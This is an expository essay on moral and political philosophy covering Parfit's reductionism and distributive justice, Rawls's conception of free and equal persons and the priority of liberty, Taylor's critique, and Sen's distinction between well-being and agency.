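In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that his argument "can only yield conclusions about relative plausibility". He concludes that utilitarianism is more plausible if reductionism is true than if it is false. He does not say how much more, and he allows that even for a reductionist it may be implausible to give distributive principles no weight. In a note to his 1973 paper, he also says that reductionism does not seem to weaken a contractual argument for principles of justice, such as Rawls's argument from the original position. It weakens only the argument that the separateness of persons by itself requires such principles. So even if Parfit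 is right, a reductionist can consistently accept everything in Rawls's theory.

### Nagel's reply and the shrinking unit

Nagel thinks that Parfit is wrong about the weight of distributive principles and that only their scope can change. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Nagel argues that the impulse towards equality requires only a distinction between persons at a time. If two people have toothache today, there are two sufferers, regardless of how either is connected to anyone next year. On Nagel's view, a theory of what makes someone the same person over time settles only the size of the units whose shares a distributive principle compares.

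Parfit answers that a change of view about the facts often makes it plausible to give a moral principle a different weight, and that anyone who thinks personal identity is an exception needs to show it. Nagel offers a reason to think it is. If concern for equality is based on differences between people at a time, a discovery about what connects a person's life over time does not affect that basis. Parfit could add that he is also a reductionist about what unites a person's experiences at a single moment. Even so, Ann does not feel Ben's toothache, and reductionism does not unite her pain with his.

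In 1973 Parfit dismissed the demand for equality between people at a given time, asking how simultaneity could have any moral importance of its own. He also expected that few people would demand fair shares for the successive selves within a life. By 1984 he had an argument for treating moments as the unit of fair shares, which starts from the imaginary division of a brain. He supposes that non-reductionism is true, and that a man who has lived in luxury divides into two people, Lefty and Righty, of whom only Righty is really him. Afterwards, both receive less than a fair share of resources. Righty has no complaint, because he enjoyed the earlier luxury. Lefty seems to remember it just as vividly, but he did not exist at the time, so one can reasonably think that he is being cheated.

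On this view, compensation requires the further fact of identity as well as psychological continuity. If reductionists are right, there is no such fact, and everyone is in Lefty's position. An earlier benefit then cannot compensate anyone for a later burden. A benefit can compensate only for a burden borne at the same time, as when the view from a mountain makes up for a freezing wind. Parfit thinks one can reasonably accept this conclusion, or reasonably deny it by holding that continuity is enough.

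If moments are the unit, a principle of equality focuses on the worst experiences, such as great pain or distress, rather than on the people with the worst lives. It then roughly coincides with negative utilitarianism, which gives relieving suffering priority over promoting happiness. Parfit finds some priority of this kind plausible, but not an absolute one.

Scheme C is a problem for treating moments as the unit. Suppose Ann and Ben changed places halfway through, so that each had one period at 10 and one at 3. The four moments would contain the same amounts as before, so someone who cared only about moments would see no improvement. Yet most people would find this much fairer than leaving Ben at 3 for his whole life. Scheme A is a problem for treating whole lives as the unit, because someone who cared only about whole lives would see nothing unfair in Ben's living at 2 beside Ann's 10,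 provided that his turn will come. These convictions seem to be about fairness, and it is not obvious that a theory of personal identity could remove either of them.

### Is a less deep fact less important?

The claim about weight depends on the assumption that when people see that a morally important fact is less deep than they believed, they can plausibly regard it as less important. Parfit states this assumption in 1973 without much defence.

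Scheffler (1982) describes in a note to *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* how someone might accept that personal identity involves less than people thought but deny that it therefore matters less. On this view, people may instead have been wrong about the nature of what matters. Scheffler credits the point to Daniels, who emphasizes it in his article on the plasticity of persons. One could compare a shopkeeper who believes that the central bank holds gold for every banknote and then learns that the vault is empty. He misunderstood what made the notes valuable, but they still buy as much as before.

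Several philosophers who accept reductionism say that they still care about persons. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, cites Susan Wolf, Mark Johnston and Robert Adams. They value persons for the place persons have in their projects and social lives, and these reasons never depended on the existence of a separate entity. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, therefore rejects the practical conclusions Parfit draws from reductionism.

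Johnston also objects to the form of the argument. Parfit seems to reason that if a person just consists in certain events, the person can matter no more than those events do. By the same reasoning, if everything just consists in tiny particles, nothing could matter unless particles did. Steuwer gives the example of the *Mona Lisa*, which consists of a poplar panel with pigments bound in oil. Nobody thinks the panel and pigments would be as valuable in any other arrangement.

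Parfit replied with cases in which reducing one thing to another does seem to make it less important. If doctors know exactly which functions a patient has lost, whether the patient counts as dead may be only a question about words, and what should matter is the loss of the functions. He thinks that questions about personal identity are like this once the other facts are known. Steuwer doubts this. A clay statue exists only because the clay does, but the statue is real, and squashing it destroys it even though all the clay remains. Parfit says that persons, too, are real and are made up of events in a brain and body, which suggests that the statue is a closer comparison than the question of whether a patient counts as dead.

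The force of Parfit's assumption seems to depend on why someone cared about personal identity. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that identity has no degrees and called it "the foundation of all rights and obligations". A follower of Reid who became a reductionist would have good reason to reconsider those rights. Someone who objects to sacrificing one person for others because each has their own plans and attachments would have much less reason to reconsider, since reductionists agree that people have plans and attachments.

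Scheffler's main point is that Parfit's argument cannot be strengthened. Darwall (1982) summarizes the reasoning in *Scheffler on Morality and Ideals of the Person*, a comment on the paper. Reductionism can weaken the appeal of theories that treat the distinctness of persons as fundamental. To rule them out, it would have to imply that persons do not exist over time in any sense, but that would rule out every moral theory, including utilitarianism, presumably because a theory of what people ought to do assumes that people persist long enough to act. If this is right, utilitarianism cannot be derived from reductionism, even if reductionism is true. Scheffler also remarks that Rawls, in his 1975 reply to Parfit, seems to have considered only the claim that mental connections can be short-lived and overlooked the claim about depth.

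### Agents, plans and connections

Even if the weight of distributive principles stays the same, reductionists need to decide what to apply them to. In a 1989 reply to Parfit, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offered a reason for choosing persons. As Steuwer summarizes her view, the practical standpoint, or the need to act as an agent, unites a person, and she can grant that no soul or further fact does so, nor even psychological connections.

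On this view, someone deciding what to do has to treat themselves as one agent, whichever metaphysical account of personal identity is true. A student who enrols in medical school begins something that takes years, and enrolling would make no sense if she regarded the future doctor as a stranger. She also has only one body to act with, so her conflicting wishes have to result in a single course of action. Steuwer mentions a related argument by Brink that if each stage of a life counted as an agent, a single person would contain a great many overlapping agents, since there are countless ways to divide a life into stages.

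Korsgaard's account explains well why people plan as if their lives were their own, and it needs no metaphysical theory of persons. But it may not settle the unit of fair shares. A ship's crew also have to act together over a long voyage, but high wages for the cook do not compensate an unpaid deckhand. Someone could accept that the clerk at thirty-five and the clerk at seventy-five belong to one agent and still ask whether the younger clerk's good years make it fair for the older one to live on very little. Korsgaard's account answers this question if we add that people are responsible for providing for their own old age, but that is a normative claim about persons, which one of the legislators in the pension dispute already held and the other rejected.

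Steuwer defends whole lives in a different way, accepting nearly everything that Parfit says about identity. Parfit's argument depends on connectedness mattering a great deal, because connectedness fades over a lifetime and continuity normally does not. Steuwer argues that continuity matters most. Suppose a woman who expects to develop Alzheimer's disease learns that somebody will torture her once she has it. Few psychological connections may remain by then. If her concern rested on connectedness, she should be less horrified than if she were going to stay healthy, and Steuwer sees no reason why she should be.

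He accepts that people want to keep their memories and characters, which Parfit took as evidence that connectedness matters. But wanting to avoid a change is different from caring less about oneself after it happens. Parents may badly want a child to be successful and happy, but they do not stop loving a child who turns out to be neither.

People also welcome some changes. Steuwer describes a young woman from a working-class family who knows that going to university will transform her outlook. If connectedness were what mattered, she ought to discount the benefits because a rather different person would receive them, which seems a strange way to think about the decision. David Shoemaker had objected that people who set out to improve themselves remain strongly connected to their later selves by the intention to improve. Steuwer replies that some improvements are unintended, as when someone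 expects parenthood to make them more responsible but has a child for other reasons.

These examples make a strong case that people should care about their whole future, but a weaker one about fairness, because dreading a later burden is not the same as being compensated for it. The woman who dreads her years with Alzheimer's might also think it wrong for a nursing home to neglect her then on the ground that she had enjoyed herself earlier.

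Connectedness would, however, be a very awkward unit for a legislature to use. Two pensioners might both have earned high salaries and now have little. One has kept the same convictions since she was thirty, while the other has undergone a religious conversion and remembers almost nothing of her career. If past wealth compensates people only to the extent that they remain connected to it, the convert is entitled to more help. Hardly anyone would design a pension system on that basis. Scheffler notes an earlier warning by the English philosopher Bernard Williams that it may be harder for moral thought to reflect degrees of personal identity than Parfit's account recognizes.

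In *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, Shoemaker (2002) considers a moderate form of reductionism that emphasizes connectedness, and he holds that connectedness can exist to different degrees between distinct persons as well as within one. If he is right, the separateness of persons is a matter of degree. For example, a married couple who have shared beliefs and plans for decades might in some respects be more connected to each other than either is to the teenager they once were.

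Steuwer resists this by asking which connections count. Parfit's relation includes remembering an experience from the inside and acting directly on an earlier intention, and in the real world nobody has these links with another person's life. A husband can remember his wife giving a speech, but he cannot remember giving it. Steuwer concludes that strong connectedness, and therefore continuity, holds only within a life. The argument is persuasive for memory and intention, but it requires treating shared values and beliefs as much less important, even between people who have shaped each other's characters.

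### Whether the belief makes people more generous

Parfit reports that becoming a reductionist made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. Psychologists have since looked for this effect. Their studies concern the effects of believing that the self does not last, not whether that belief is true.

In the first of four studies in *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013), 125 adults had a one-in-four chance of winning 6 dollars and decided how much of any winnings to give to the charity Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. The participants then rated how far the features that made them who they were would persist over the next year. Among those who would wait a year, people who expected to change more tended to give more, with a modest correlation of 0.26. Among those who would wait a week,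 there was no significant correlation.

A correlation could have many causes, so the researchers tried to change the belief in the next two studies. Participants read a passage describing research that suggested either that people's characteristics remain stable or that they change. Among 155 adults, and again among 140 students at Columbia University, those who read about change gave significantly more of the money due in a year. The passages again made no significant difference to how much participants gave of the money due in a week. The students also chose between a sum of money tomorrow and larger sums in a year. Those who had read about change chose the later sum about 18 times on average, compared with nearly 22 times for those who had read about stability.

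In the fourth study, 68 people divided an imaginary 155 dollars between their future selves and people close to them. Across 21 choices, the average gift was larger when participants felt more connected to the other person than to the future self, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was much weaker for individual participants, with a median of 0.34 among those who divided the money first and 0.10 among those who rated their connections first. In a pilot study, people had rated themselves about 20 points more connected to the person closest to them than to themselves in thirty years. This fits Shoemaker's suggestion that connectedness can hold between different people, at least if feeling connected is a good guide to being connected.

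The experiments support the first half of Parfit's report, that he cared less about his own future, better than the second, that he cared more about other people. Bartels and colleagues attribute the larger gifts to participants valuing their future selves less, which left more room for the interests of others. Every dollar that went to the charity came from the future self, so the gifts could have grown without any increase in concern for the charity. Participants had also read about changes in personality, and nobody had tried to convince them that there is no further fact of personal identity.

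Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, studied people whose tradition teaches that the lasting self is an illusion. According to *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, more than 500 people took part, including Americans, Hindus, lay Buddhists from India and Bhutan, and Tibetan Buddhists living in monasteries in India. The monastic Tibetans denied the continuity of the self especially strongly. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that such people would fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death significantly more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. They differed from the other groups in many ways besides their view of the self, so the comparison cannot show that the doctrine made them less generous. But it is evidence against the view that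 people who deny a lasting self will generally care less about their own future.

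## Persons as free and equal: how Rawls gets from the conception to the principles

Parfit conceded that his view of personal identity does not seem to weaken a contractual argument such as Rawls's. Rawls begins from a view of how citizens should regard one another when they settle the basic terms of their society, not from an account of what makes someone the same person over time. He describes citizens as free and equal persons and argues that their representatives would choose his two principles. His argument for the priority of the basic liberties depends most clearly on this conception of the person.

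### Two powers and three kinds of freedom

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), Rawls starts from the idea of social cooperation, which he distinguishes from merely coordinated activity. Prisoners breaking stones under guard may be well coordinated, but they are not cooperating in his sense, because nobody has offered them terms they could reasonably accept. Cooperation requires fair terms, which each participant may reasonably be expected to accept if everyone else does. Each participant must also have some advantage of their own to pursue. Rawls calls the element of fair terms the Reasonable and the element of individual advantage the Rational.

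The two moral powers correspond to these elements. A sense of justice, which corresponds to the Reasonable, is the capacity to understand and apply fair terms, and to act from them as well as in accordance with them. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector is watching acts in accordance with fair terms but not from them. The capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good corresponds to the Rational. Such a conception normally includes final ends, attachments to people and groups, and a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that explains why these matter. Besides these two powers, Rawls assumes that each person has a particular conception of the good at any given time, and part of his argument for liberty depends on this assumption.

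Persons are equal, on this account, because they all have the two powers to the minimum degree that full cooperation requires. A judge may have a finer sense of justice than a bus driver, and the bus driver a better thought-out plan of life. If both have enough of each power to be full members of society, they are equal citizens. Their different abilities matter when they apply for particular jobs, but not for their basic rights. (Where the minimum lies, and what a society owes to people below it, is a separate problem.)

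In the 1985 article, Rawls lists three respects in which citizens regard themselves as free. One is that they can revise their conception of the good. A woman who leaves her church may feel that she has become a different person, and her family may agree, but what Rawls calls her public identity has not changed, and she still owns her house and has the same basic rights as before.

Citizens also regard themselves as "self-originating sources of valid claims", which for Rawls means that their claims carry weight even when they do not derive from duties owed to society. If the woman asks for Saturdays off because her new faith forbids work then, she does not need to show that her employer or the country will benefit. Her claim comes from a religious duty, but Rawls still counts it as self-originating, as long as her faith is compatible with the shared conception of justice.

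Finally, citizens can take responsibility for their ends by adjusting their aims to the means they can reasonably expect to have, so a stronger desire does not give someone a stronger claim. Rawls contrasts this with a principle of proportionate satisfaction, which would divide resources so that everyone realizes their conception of the good to the same degree. Suppose one citizen's religion calls for pilgrimages costing 90,000, another citizen's plans would cost 10,000, and 50,000 is available. Proportionate satisfaction would give the pilgrim 45,000 and the other citizen 5,000, so that each could carry out half of their plans. Rawls thinks this would be socially divisive because people's shares would depend on the content of their faith. He would instead give each a fair share of resources and expect the pilgrim to plan shorter journeys.

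### From the powers to primary goods

Representatives behind the veil of ignorance do not know what the people they represent want. Rawls deals with this by ascribing to everyone higher-order interests in developing and exercising the two moral powers. These interests are higher-order because they concern how people form and pursue their other aims. A young man who wants to take over his father's farm, for example, also has an interest in being able to consider whether farming suits him and to do something else if it does not. His representative can protect that interest without knowing that he wants to farm.

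Rawls justifies each kind of primary good by its use in exercising the two powers or in pursuing whatever conception of the good someone has. The basic liberties are background conditions for developing and using the powers. Freedom of movement and choice of occupation let people pursue different ends and change them if they decide to. Offices and positions of responsibility let people exercise their capacities for self-government. Income and wealth are useful for a wide range of ends. The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions that give citizens a lively sense of their own worth and the confidence to pursue their aims.

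In 1971 Rawls introduced primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. He revised this definition in his Columbia University lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), basing it on what free and equal citizens need.

On the older account, survey results could change the list of primary goods. Suppose researchers found that most people would gladly sell their vote for a second-hand car. If primary goods were whatever rational people happen to want most, this would be a reason to give the vote less importance. On the revised account it would not, because citizens need the vote to apply their sense of justice to their institutions, however little some of them care about it. Rawls adds that a survey might find few shared final ends, and that those might not suit the purposes of a theory of justice. He still relies on general facts, such as how children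 develop and how people depend on one another, but a normative conception of the person determines which of these facts are relevant.

This makes the argument for liberty more secure, but Rawls can no longer tell someone who would sell the vote that they are mistaken about their own preferences. He has to say instead that their preferences are the wrong measure for questions of justice, which they may want him to justify.

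### How the original position represents the conception

Rawls divides the conception of the person between the representatives and the rules they work under. The representatives embody only the Rational and have no prior principles of justice to guide them. The Reasonable enters through the rules, which limit what the representatives know and how they may reach agreement.

These limits correspond to features of the conception. Because citizens are equal, their representatives are placed symmetrically. The veil of ignorance reflects the conviction, which Rawls expects his readers to share, that occupying a particular social position is not a good reason to accept, or to expect others to accept, principles that favour it. Because these conditions make the agreement fair, the representatives do not need to be fair-minded and can each seek the best terms for those they represent.

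In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. He retracted this in 1985 as a very misleading error, since he had never meant to derive justice from rationality alone. The representatives choose rationally, but under conditions that already express a moral view of the people they represent.

### The priority of the basic liberties

Priority means that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. In one of Rawls's examples, a government may not deny some groups the vote on the ground that they would use it to block policies needed for economic growth. The rule applies even if the people who would lose the liberty would also benefit economically. It does not forbid regulation, such as rules of order that let people speak in turn at a meeting. It applies only where conditions are favourable enough for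 people to exercise the liberties effectively.

This is a very strict rule, and in 1973 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Rawls had not adequately explained why the representatives would accept it. One of Rawls's original arguments, which he later withdrew, was that economic gains matter less and less, relative to liberty, as a society grows richer. But even if an extra 1,000 a year matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, it still matters a little, so a large enough sum could outweigh a small enough loss of liberty. The argument shows only that larger economic gains are needed to outweigh a loss of liberty as a society grows richer, whereas Rawls wanted to show that no economic gain could justify such a loss.

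Rawls develops his new argument most fully for liberty of conscience. In a hypothetical country, four people in five belong to one church and the rest to another. A proposed ban on the smaller church's services would save money on policing and leave everyone slightly richer. A representative knows that the person they represent may have firm religious convictions, but not which ones. Rawls thinks the representative may not gamble on that person belonging to the larger church, even at odds of four to one. Gambling would show that the representative did not take such convictions seriously, or did not know what a religious conviction was.

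This step uses the veil and the assumption that each person already has a particular conception of the good. It does not rely on the power to revise that conception. Rawls admits that, strictly speaking, the step is not an argument, because it only draws attention to the fact that people regard some convictions as non-negotiable. He says discussion reaches an impasse with anyone who believes all human interests can be traded at some rate of exchange. He can then only show that the liberties belong to a workable conception of justice that fits the convictions of a democratic society.

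Two further grounds depend on the power to form and revise a conception of the good. On the first, the power matters as a means, because people's present way of life may not be the best for them and they need to be free to examine it, make mistakes and change course. On the second, the power is part of what some people value. They want to understand why their beliefs are true and their ends worth pursuing, and to make these their own instead of taking them ready-made from their neighbours. They may well end up reaffirming the faith they grew up in. Rawls does not criticize people who never examine their beliefs, but he wants institutions under which anyone can.

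Rawls draws three more grounds from the sense of justice. The representatives may consider only what is good for the people they represent and cannot value justice for its own sake. They can still see that everyone benefits from living among people who reliably keep to fair terms, and that this is better than depending on severe and costly punishment. Rawls argues that his principles would produce the most stable cooperation, partly because they openly guarantee equal liberties, and this guarantee does not depend on uncertain calculations of the greatest total benefit. He also argues that a public guarantee of equal liberty supports self-respect, since citizens who affirm it show that they regard one another as trustworthy and each other's way of life as worth protecting.

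Rawls's remaining ground, which is less familiar, starts with a group of musicians who could each have learned any instrument in the orchestra. None has time to master them all, so each takes up one, and together they achieve what none could achieve alone. He thinks a society can resemble this group if its members see their different activities as contributions to a shared life. They are more likely to do so under principles that treat each as a free and equal participant.

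The same conception determines which liberties are basic. Citizens need the political liberties and freedom of thought to judge their institutions by their sense of justice, and they need liberty of conscience and freedom of association to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Freedom of the person and the rule of law protect all the others. Rawls includes a right to personal property, which gives people some independence, but excludes both a right to own factories or natural resources and the socialist counterpart, an equal right to take part in controlling them. He thinks that neither of the excluded rights is necessary for the two powers, and that a society should choose between private and social ownership later, based on its history and circumstances.

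Rawls looks for a "fully adequate" scheme of basic liberties, which gives everyone the conditions they need to develop both moral powers and exercise them on the questions that matter most. His argument does not require a society to maximize the use of these powers. He thinks it would be absurd to count how often people reaffirm their conception of the good, and madness to create more occasions for just action in order to increase the amount of it.

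The representatives choose from a short list of principles drawn from the history of political philosophy, and Rawls tries to show only that they would prefer his two principles to the traditional alternatives. He says explicitly that he does not need to show that the conception of the person alone yields the liberties and their priority. He also relies on the record of democratic constitutions as evidence that the liberties on his list can be secured together.

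### Kantian constructivism

In what Rawls calls Kantian constructivism, a procedure of construction, here the original position, connects a particular conception of the person with first principles of justice. He contrasts this with rational intuitionism, the view that moral principles are true independently of any such procedure and that people can know them by reason.

An intuitionist could use the original position like a criminal trial. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a good trial is likely to find out which. Similarly, impartial people in the original position would be more likely to recognize what justice requires. Rawls uses it more like a raffle, which has no correct winner until someone draws a ticket, and in which whoever wins a fair draw is the right winner, although the representatives choose for reasons and not by chance. In a passage from the 1980 lectures,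 quoted in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* (Jezzi 2016), he denies that the representatives get a clear view of "a prior and independent moral order". Constructivists hold that there is no such order, and that the principles resulting from the procedure determine which facts count as reasons of justice.

The conception of the person matters far more in constructivism than in intuitionism. For an intuitionist, a poor conception might lead people to mistaken beliefs about justice, but it wouldn't change justice itself. A constructivist who starts from a different conception can arrive at different principles, and there is no independent standard by which to call them wrong, so a critic has to attack the conception or the procedure. This leaves open whether Rawls can defend his conception without already assuming the principles.

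Philosophers disagree about how much constructivism implies about moral truth. Rawls says in the lectures that it is better to call the principles "most reasonable for us" than to call them true. Jezzi nevertheless argues that the lectures make the most sense if moral truth consists in correspondence with facts fixed by the procedure. By 1985 Rawls was trying to avoid the issue, and he regretted putting "moral theory" in the title of the lectures because he had meant to discuss only political justice. The principles depend on the conception of the person whether one calls them true or merely reasonable.

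### Changing the conception

Replacing the conception and running the argument again shows how much the conception contributes. Rawls contrasts it with societies in which people's claims count only if they derive from duties to society or from assigned roles in a hierarchy. On a medieval manor, a tenant might ask the lord to repair the mill because he owes the lord flour, but his wish to become a weaver would give him no claim. It would make little sense for his representative to ignore his role, because all his claims come from it. There would also be no reason to place the representatives symmetrically, since lord and tenant do not have equal standing. In a slave society, the slaves would have no representative. The original position could hardly be set up in either society, so its fairness depends on regarding people as equal sources of claims.

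A subtler change is to keep the symmetry and the veil but suppose that people have no interest in revising their ends. In the country with two churches, every adult would then have fixed religious convictions and regard them as non-negotiable. The representatives would still refuse to ban the smaller church, because that refusal never depended on the power to revise. But they would have much less reason to protect the freedom to leave a church. If both churches asked the state to punish members who left, the representatives might well agree, since the people they represent would never want to leave and might value a community that nobody deserts. The result would be toleration between churches without much liberty inside them. Rawls's own principles rule this out. Citizens may submit to religious authority, but Rawls insists that the law must always leave them free to change their affiliation.

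Now suppose that people have only ordinary desires, all of which they would trade for one another at some rate. Each person gets 100 units of satisfaction from income and 10 from being free to worship. Banning the smaller church would raise each person's satisfaction from income to 105, so members of the larger church would have 115 units in total and members of the smaller one 105. A representative with a four in five chance of representing a member of the larger church could expect 113 units with the ban and 110 without it. If the representative knew these figures and wanted the highest expected satisfaction, they would choose the ban. If worship were worth 30 units, they could expect 129 with the ban and 130 without it, and would reject it. A more cautious representative, who looked only at the worst outcome, would reject the ban in both cases, because members of the smaller church would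 have 105 units with it and at least 110 without it. But if worship were worth only 4 units, even the cautious representative would accept the ban, because members of the smaller church would have 105 units with it and 104 without it.

So even cautious representatives in a fair procedure will give liberty priority only if they believe that the people they represent have interests that no amount of income can outweigh. Hart suspected that Rawls had tacitly supplied this belief by giving the representatives a private ideal of his own, a public-spirited citizen who values political activity above material comfort. Rawls accepts that a liberal conception of the person underlies the argument but denies that it is this ideal. Citizens need not love politics, and he expects political activity to have a fairly small place in most people's lives in a large modern state. The liberal conception enters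 the argument through the limits on the representatives' choice, the account of primary goods, and the representatives' knowledge that citizens have the two powers.

In his reply, Rawls is right about what the conception contains, and he concedes the more important part of Hart's point. Hart had objected to Rawls's claim that the priority of liberty rests on interests that every rational self-interested person has. Rawls now agrees that the priority of liberty rests instead on a conception of the person.

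### How strong the conception has to be

One can accept that persons have the two moral powers and still doubt that this justifies a strict priority for liberty. Taylor (2003), in *Rawls’s Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, argues that most of Rawls's arguments commit what he calls the Inference Fallacy. In them, Rawls infers from the fact that the basic liberties serve some very important interest that no amount of any other good could justify giving up any part of them. But people constantly accept small losses in important things, as when parents who care enormously about their children's safety still drive them to the seaside.

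Taylor applies this test to each argument. Equal liberties may support self-respect, but a very small restriction on everyone would humiliate nobody. Liberty may also contribute to stability, but a fine for advocating race hatred might make a society more stable. He thinks the argument from non-negotiable convictions does better. People who believed that obeying a law would bring them eternal damnation might be psychologically unable to obey it, so the representatives should not commit them to principles that would permit such a law. Taylor accepts that this argument supports strict priority for religious liberty, and he extends it to bodily integrity. He doubts that it covers freedom of speech, since stable democracies restrict libel and obscenity in quite different ways without intolerably straining their citizens.

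He thinks only one argument, which he calls the Hierarchy Argument, can support strict priority for nearly all the liberties. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls says that free persons have a highest-order interest in shaping their other interests under conditions of freedom. If this interest comes strictly before the interest in advancing one's ends, then the liberties that protect it come strictly before income and wealth. The conclusion no longer goes beyond the premise, because the premise already ranks the interests strictly.

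Taylor defends that ranking by appealing to Kant's idea of autonomy. On Taylor's reading, a rational person weeds out some desires, encourages others, and arranges the rest into a plan of life, rather than simply obeying the strongest desire. Someone who gave up the conditions for doing this in exchange for more satisfaction would be giving up their autonomy and living by impulse, as other animals do. This view is much stronger than the claim that people can revise their ends, because it implies that the ability to choose one's ends matters more than any amount of success in achieving them.

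Taylor sees that people need more than liberty in order to choose their ends. Freedom of speech is of little use without schools, meeting places and time to think. He therefore says the priority of liberty begins only when a society is rich enough for its citizens to form plans of life meaningfully. Before then, the society may temporarily restrict liberties if that is the best way to become rich enough. Afterwards, it may not restrict them to help people carry out their plans.

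One difficulty with this answer is that better schools and more leisure would presumably keep helping people to think about their lives after a society had passed the threshold. Taylor says that even a small restriction on a basic liberty threatens the highest-order interest, however slightly. If a tiny loss of free speech counts as a threat, it is hard to see why a tiny loss of education does not. A society might then have to weigh one against the other, even if it cared only about its citizens' autonomy.

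The political liberties pose a further problem, because people could apparently form and revise plans of life without a vote. Taylor thinks voting helps to protect the other liberties but doubts it is strictly necessary. In a later chapter, *The Priority of Liberty*, he proposes to repair the argument with Rawls's remarks on how the interest in being reasonable ranks against the interest in being rational. He acknowledges that this repair casts doubt on Rawls's claim that political and civil liberties have equal weight.

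In *A Theory of Justice*, the reason for people to rank their interests as the Hierarchy Argument requires is that they desire to express their nature as free and equal rational beings. Rawls says that this desire cannot be balanced against others. Someone who practises the piano occasionally has partly satisfied a desire to play, but someone who acts justly only when it is convenient has not expressed this nature even in part.

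Interpreters still disagree about the status of this desire. On one reading, it belongs to human beings as such, although it may need the right society to bring it out. Rawls's talk of "nature" and his treatment of the two powers as natural capacities suggest this reading. On the other reading, being free and equal is an ideal that people who grow up in a liberal democracy come to admire and try to live up to. Rawls also writes of expressing what people can be, not only what they are. The second reading fits his method better, since he wanted to argue from weak and widely accepted premises, and the claim that everyone who has ever lived had such a desire, even a dormant one, is neither. In his later work he dropped the idea of expressing one's nature and said only that citizens who grow up with a public ideal of free and equal citizenship may come to want to be that kind of person.

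The priority of liberty needs a different kind of theory of persons on each reading. If the desire is part of human nature, the argument relies partly on psychology, and good evidence that many people lack the desire would count against it. If the desire is for an ideal, such evidence would not refute the argument, but people who do not share the ideal would need a reason to adopt it.

Taylor thinks many of them will never find one. A utilitarian who values the satisfaction of desire is unlikely to agree that choosing one's ends always takes priority over achieving them. He concludes that strict priority cannot be part of the agreement on principles of justice that Rawls later hoped for among citizens with different religious and philosophical outlooks. Such citizens might agree to give the basic liberties special but not unlimited weight. *The Priority of Liberty: Political not Kantian*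 is a reply to Taylor that resists this conclusion. It tries to defend the priority without the Kantian interpretation, because appeals to the value of autonomy are likely to be controversial in a society with many reasonable outlooks.

The disagreement is easier to understand once we see that Rawls's short list of alternatives includes utilitarianism but not a principle that gives the liberties very great though limited weight. The two moral powers seem a good reason to prefer Rawls's principles to utilitarianism, but they give much less support for preferring strict priority to very great weight. That preference does seem to require something like Taylor's Kantian ranking. Citizens who reject the ranking could still have a practical reason to write strict protection into a constitution. As Taylor points out, even utilitarians might support it if they expected legislatures to gradually weaken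 the liberties once exceptions were allowed.

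## Persons as bearers of interests and as agents

Taylor's case for the strict priority of liberty assumes that choosing one's aims matters more than any amount of success in achieving them. Utilitarians reject this partly because they think of persons as bearers of interests, whose lives can go well or badly for them. Taylor thinks of persons mainly as agents, who set and pursue aims. Most adults are both, but philosophers who start from interests are likely to measure people's shares differently from those who start from agency, and may reach different principles.

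### Where well-being and agency come apart

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that we can view a person in terms of well-being or agency, and that neither view can subsume the other. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he gives the example of someone who fights successfully for a cause but makes great personal sacrifices, perhaps even dying for it. Success may be a great achievement for the person as an agent without bringing a corresponding gain in well-being.

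Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A woman who helps a sick neighbour acts from sympathy if helping makes her feel so much better that she gains overall, and from commitment if she helps although she will be worse off overall. Economists often infer how well off people are from what they choose, but Sen points out that people also choose things for the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great-aunt, and such choices are weak evidence of their own well-being.

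People can also do well without exercising much agency. A man in a well-run institution may be healthy, safe and content even though the staff decide what he eats, where he goes and whom he sees.

The distinction matters for justice because it affects who counts as worse off. Suppose a woman spends ten years and most of her savings on a campaign to clean up a river, and wins, but is now poor and in bad health. A legislature that compared people by their well-being would put her among those who need help and might spend public money making up for a sacrifice she chose, which is an unattractive result. Comparing people by their success in achieving their aims is also unattractive, because the legislature would then count her as fortunate and might instead help a healthy millionaire whose campaign had failed.

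Scanlon made a related point in "Preference and Urgency" (1975). A man may be willing to go without decent food in order to build a monument to his god, but it does not follow that others have as much reason to help him build it as to feed him. The strength of his claim on others seems to depend more on his interests than on how much he cares about his aims.

### Dividing twenty units

Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or moving about, functionings. Suppose a society has 20 units of resources to divide between two people. A turns each unit into 1 unit of functioning. B has a disability and gets only 0.5 from each. Three rules give three different divisions:

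| Rule | Units for A and B | Functioning of A and B | Total functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total functioning | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 20 |
| Equal resources | 10 and 10 | 10 and 5 | 15 |
| Equal functioning | 6.7 and 13.3 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 13.3 |

The total is greatest when A gets everything, because moving a unit from B to A adds 0.5. Their functioning is equal only when B has twice as many units as A.

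A utilitarian will choose the division in the top row if satisfaction rises in step with functioning. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objects that this may leave a disabled person doubly worse off, with less benefit from each unit and fewer units.

The example exaggerates the problem, because extra resources usually do less good the more a person already has. Suppose instead that x units give A a functioning of 2√x and B a functioning of √x, so that B still gets half as much from any given amount. The utilitarian now moves units until one more would do equal good for either person, which gives 16 to A and 4 to B. A's functioning is then 8 and B's is 2. Equal functioning requires the reverse, 4 units for A and 16 for B, and leaves each at 4. With diminishing returns, the utilitarian therefore gives B something, but still much less than A.

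Sen objects that, for a utilitarian, B's claim depends only on how efficiently B can turn resources into benefit, not on how badly off B is. He does not claim that utilitarians always favour the able-bodied. In the original example, if 8 of the units could buy B a wheelchair that added 12 to B's functioning, a utilitarian would buy it, because A would get only 8 from the same units.

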